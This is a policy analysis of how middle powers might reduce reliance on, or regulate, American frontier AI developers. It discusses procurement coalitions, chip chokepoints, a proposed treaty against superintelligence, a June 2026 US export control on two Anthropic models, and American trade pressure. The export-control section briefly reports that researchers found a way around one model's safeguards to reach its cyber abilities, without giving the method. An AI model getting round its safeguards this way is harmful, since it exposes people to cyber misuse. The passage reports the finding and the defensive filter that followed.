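*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in fields such as telecoms, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to each other's suppliers. Companies could borrow against the guaranteed orders, as Airbus did when it was new. Public authorities in the EU already buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. By comparison, the EU's tender for large AI data centres, opened in July, offers up to €10 billion of public money.

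Brookings recommends that these countries develop AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. It does not expect them to match American chatbots, since five US companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could obstruct it.

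To hold the group together, the Brookings plan would give members access to shared computing and contracts in return for their contributions, and end that access if they stopped contributing. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block spending to extract concessions. The plan faces a legal obstacle because World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers, although they contain security exceptions. It also needs several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly supply tens of billions.

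Brookings' proposal is meant to make its members less dependent on American developers, not to change how those developers behave. The members could add safety conditions to their purchasing contracts, but frontier developers would lose little business by refusing them, because American AI platforms are less established in the sectors Brookings recommends.

A cheaper option is to buy American models on better terms. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that middle powers cannot build frontier AI and should negotiate long-term national agreements to import it. He sees three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, which a country can limit by staying able to switch suppliers. It may ration computing power when demand is high, so the country should have several suppliers and some data centres of its own. Or it may cut the country off entirely. Leicht thinks nobody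 can remove this last risk, but allies could keep a weaker developer such as Mistral as a fallback and run their most sensitive systems on secure computers at home.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Middle powers are much stronger in hardware than in models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory they use. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and wafers. If these countries jointly refused to supply American data centres, frontier developers would soon have trouble expanding.

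Carrying out the threat would be much harder. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in San Diego, and as Brookings notes, American export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, so Washington could also stop ASML's production. An embargo on new machines would take years to have much effect, because existing factories would keep running. An embargo on finished chips would work faster, but Taiwan would have to impose it on the United States, which sells it weapons.

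So far the Netherlands and Japan have used their position mostly as Washington wanted. In January 2023 both agreed to restrict exports of chip-making equipment to China, after the United States imposed its own controls without them. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner. China then blocked exports of the company's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months of the takeover.

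Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. South Korean manufacturers found other suppliers and developed their own, and their purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell steeply. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is concerned more broadly that states using export controls as a weapon undermine the multilateral control systems they also rely on, because those systems rest on shared security reasons and do not single out countries.

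Supporters can reply that a country may benefit from controlling a chokepoint without cutting off supply. The research group Forethought recommends building more factories, robots and semiconductors because powerful AI will need them. Chatham House suggests trading specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Brookings argues that mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint, but warns against presenting it as a means of pressure. None of the three proposes using chips to demand safety tests, and guaranteed supply is a more realistic goal.

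### A treaty against superintelligence

Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want to go much further and prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They believe it could cause human extinction or give one state permanent dominance. A middle power can neither win a race to build it nor stop the race alone. That leaves it with what they call a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty.

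Their alternative is a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It has six steps.

1. Countries sign, but the agreement takes effect only when the signatories represent at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population. Until then, nobody bears the cost of confronting a superpower.
2. Members join a verification system that checks whether anyone is doing forbidden research.
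3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
4. The agreement ties each kind of forbidden research to a penalty, from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members impose the penalty at once, so that retaliation does not fall on one of them.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
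6. Staying outside becomes more expensive as the group grows. Eventually one superpower joins, which leaves the other isolated and likely to follow.

The first step is difficult because the EU's members plus Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. To make up the population, they would need India, or several very populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in February 2026.

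The third step would require members to give up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before they got anything in return. Companies and hospitals that had built these products into their work would object, as would the officials who use them to find security flaws.

Imposing penalties in unison would protect members against retaliation only if Washington punished them all alike, and it could instead offer one country an exemption. One of the plan's authors conceded this, saying there had been no time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought governments would resist such offers only if they were deeply convinced of the danger.

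The plan assumes that economic pressure works best early, because a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence would accept enormous losses to get there. It anticipates that more extreme measures would then be necessary. AISI's warning that developers already use AI to build their next models suggests that the period when economic pressure would be enough may be short.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop a superpower from outside. But he thinks countries could not be persuaded to join, because the plan commits them fully, gives them no way to back out and richly rewards any country that defects. The best defence of the plan against these objections is that a government that expected extinction or permanent subjugation would accept a deep recession to avoid it, much as countries accept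 ruinous losses in a war for survival.

The plan therefore depends on how many governments come to believe this. Miotti (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, makes the case publicly in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, Canadian MPs and senators from several parties have asked their government to negotiate a ban that countries could verify. Politicians risk very little by signing such a statement, whereas the plan would call for Canada to embargo the United States, which buys about three-quarters of its exports.

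### Leicht's case against regulating from abroad

Leicht directs most of his essay at milder measures, including the EU's AI Act. He thinks AI safety advocates should stop using middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop models.

Leicht argues that foreign regulation of American companies works only while few people notice it. Mid-level officials agree on the substance, companies build routines for complying, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. He sees the GDPR as the success story. Opposition comes sooner with each new law. AI is now a prominent issue everywhere, and the US government watches who regulates its companies, so Leicht concludes that foreigners can no longer govern American developers.

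Visible regulation invites retaliation from the United States. A developer that finds a requirement too burdensome can ask the US government for help, and European governments already limit which disputes they take on because they fear the US response. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming of such regulation.

His third point is that a middle power has limited leverage over the United States and needs that leverage for its own interests. A rule that makes frontier models safer benefits everyone, but the country that imposes it faces the political consequences. Leicht adds that these efforts hurt safety advocates, because American opponents can dismiss their ideas as European and governments at home stop trusting them on other subjects. He would rather advocates helped middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, cope with lost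 jobs and tax revenue, and avoid wars that new technology might set off. A country that became stronger this way might one day influence AI development.

Events in 2026 only partly support the claim about publicity. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, but its duties on frontier models went ahead publicly. The Commission sent formal requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied. Leicht predicts that enforcement will fail when the Commission orders a company to do something expensive, which it has not yet done with either company. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok amid worldwide publicity, and the outcry probably helped them. But they wanted changes to a product, and Leicht's argument is about rules on how models are developed.

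A safety duty may be less likely to provoke American retaliation if the United States has something similar. Three American states require developers to publish safety frameworks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in early June asking developers to let federal agencies test models for 30 days before release. A foreign government that asked for the same tests would add little to developers' burden, but it might still annoy the US government, which interrupted Britain's tests that September.

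Leicht also treats leverage as something a country uses up. That fits the case of the Japanese chemicals, but when a regulator carries out one threat, companies may believe the next. After Indonesia blocked several unregistered services in 2022, most companies that received later warnings did register. Testing can also benefit the country that does it. Britain, for example, needs to know what attackers could do with a new model.

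Leicht has a stronger argument when he doubts that the transparency the EU's rules add to California's was worth the effort, because the two sets of rules overlap heavily. A middle power that followed with a third version would risk a dispute with Washington for an even smaller gain in transparency.

### The export control of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

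Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was on general sale, so most of the people affected lost access to Fable 5. They included users in Britain, whose AISI had helped test its safeguards before release.

The control lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company and the government were then still discussing when its foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

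The government and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the export controls. The government imposed them after Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. Anthropic says the workaround exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

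Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers were surprised. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and its published opinions had indicated that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

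No middle power has got a frontier developer to do as much as the US government did with one letter and no new statute. The letter made Anthropic withdraw its best products within hours. Before they returned, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised federal agencies wider access to new models before release, dedicated staff and substantial computing power. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, but the withdrawal and the filter clearly resulted from the order.

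Politicians abroad reacted at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and said countries would be at fault if they did not diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity that others can unplug, and that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session at the G7 summit in France, according to the G7 Research Group.

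There was less new policy. The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, and Canada launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy the next day, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Both came before the order, which strengthened the case for them but did not cause them. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who spoke to Nolan, doubts that Europe should pay to match American models if the difference is only a few percentage points, and favours smaller models that need less power.

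The control may also help China. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the most capable Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. If the developers have published a model's weights, an American order cannot switch off a copy that a hospital in Toronto has already downloaded, though the hospital would still rely on a Chinese company for the next version.

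### Digital rules in American trade deals

The United States also uses trade pressure to change other countries' digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The clearest case of a country giving in to such pressure was Canada, which in June 2025 was about to collect a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax. The talks resumed, but on 1 August he raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35%.

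India's experience was similar. It abolished a 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, but by the end of August it faced American tariffs of 50%, including 25 percentage points for buying Russian oil. Giving up a rule therefore does not guarantee a government lasting protection.

Several agreements contain promises about future rules.

| Country | Promise on digital rules | Possible effect on AI rules |
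|---|---|---|
| Canada and Mexico (in force since 2020) | Not to demand source code as a condition of sale, except for specific investigations and similar purposes | Could limit routine inspection of a model's code, but not tests of its behaviour |
| Malaysia (signed October 2025) | No discriminatory digital taxes; to consult Washington before digital trade deals that threaten essential US interests | Could slow its entry into a coalition |
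| South Korea (November 2025) | No discrimination or unnecessary barriers in laws on digital services and online platforms | Gives Washington grounds to object to AI duties |

These promises have not stopped all AI regulation. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule. Neither measure placed many requirements on how American developers train or test their models.

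Britain's case is harder to judge. In September 2025 it signed a technology deal with the United States covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The text made the deal's start depend on progress on a wider trade agreement. That December the United States suspended work on the deal, reportedly out of frustration over issues including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The two governments had revived it by October 2026.

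Britain had no law on frontier models to repeal, so American pressure would show mainly in bills that ministers delayed or did not introduce, such as the AI bill they reportedly delayed in 2025. Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing access to models may also discourage such bills. No middle power is publicly known to have repealed a rule on frontier models because of an American trade demand, but few have had such a rule.

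Washington may also object to coalitions as such. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling countries that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department had sent it. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also apply to a group of middle powers. Japan, South Korea and the EU, all of which Brookings wants in its proposed coalition, have signed up to Pax Silica and would have to ask whether they could belong to both.

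### Why a coalition of three can fall apart

Suppose three states demand a change in training that would cost a developer $70 million a year. The developer earns $30 million in each state. If all three threaten to block its models, it stands to lose $90 million, so it complies. If one state drops out, only $60 million is at stake, and the developer leaves the other two markets.

In a hypothetical example of the incentives, each member state values the safer model at $20 million a year. American tariffs cost each member $8 million, and losing the developer's models would cost a member another $10 million.

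| What happens ($ million a year, invented) | Each state that stays | The state that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All three stay | 20 − 8 = 12 | – |
| One leaves with no reward | −8 − 10 = −18 | 0 |
| One leaves for an American offer worth 15 | −18 | 15 |
| The same, but it forfeits joint contracts worth 5 | −18 | 15 − 5 = 10 |

Without an American offer, all three states do best if they all stay, but each will stay only if it trusts the others to do the same. A state that stays gains $12 million if both partners stay and loses $18 million if either leaves. If it thinks each partner will stay with probability *p*, and the two decide independently, staying is worth 12*p*² − 18(1 − *p*²) million dollars, which is positive only if *p* is above about 77%. A state that thinks each partner is 70% likely to stay would therefore leave, even though it wants the coalition to succeed.

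An offer of $15 million makes things worse, because one state then gains more by leaving the coalition than by staying. The other two then have good reason to give up as well. Washington can break up the coalition by rewarding only one country, and the other two get nothing.

If leaving also means losing $5 million a year in shared purchasing under joint contracts, the offer is worth only $10 million to a state, less than the $12 million it gets by staying. Brookings' rule that benefits should depend on continued contributions is meant to have this effect. Washington could raise its offer above $17 million, but breaking the coalition would then cost it more.

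If a fourth state of the same size joins, the developer risks $120 million, so it would still comply if one state left. But the state that left would still get the safer model, which the developer trains once for all markets, without paying the tariff. It would get $20 million instead of $12 million, so each state would prefer to be the one outside.

Coalitions are more stable when members benefit even if others leave. The June article from Chatham House proposes this kind of cooperation against cyberattacks. The existing network of government AI institutes would share information about threats and would also support teams that could help across borders in a crisis. Two institutes are enough to start, and if Washington persuaded one of five to withdraw, the other four could keep warning each other. Members could find more flaws in published models together than any of them could alone, but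 the network would not force developers to do anything.
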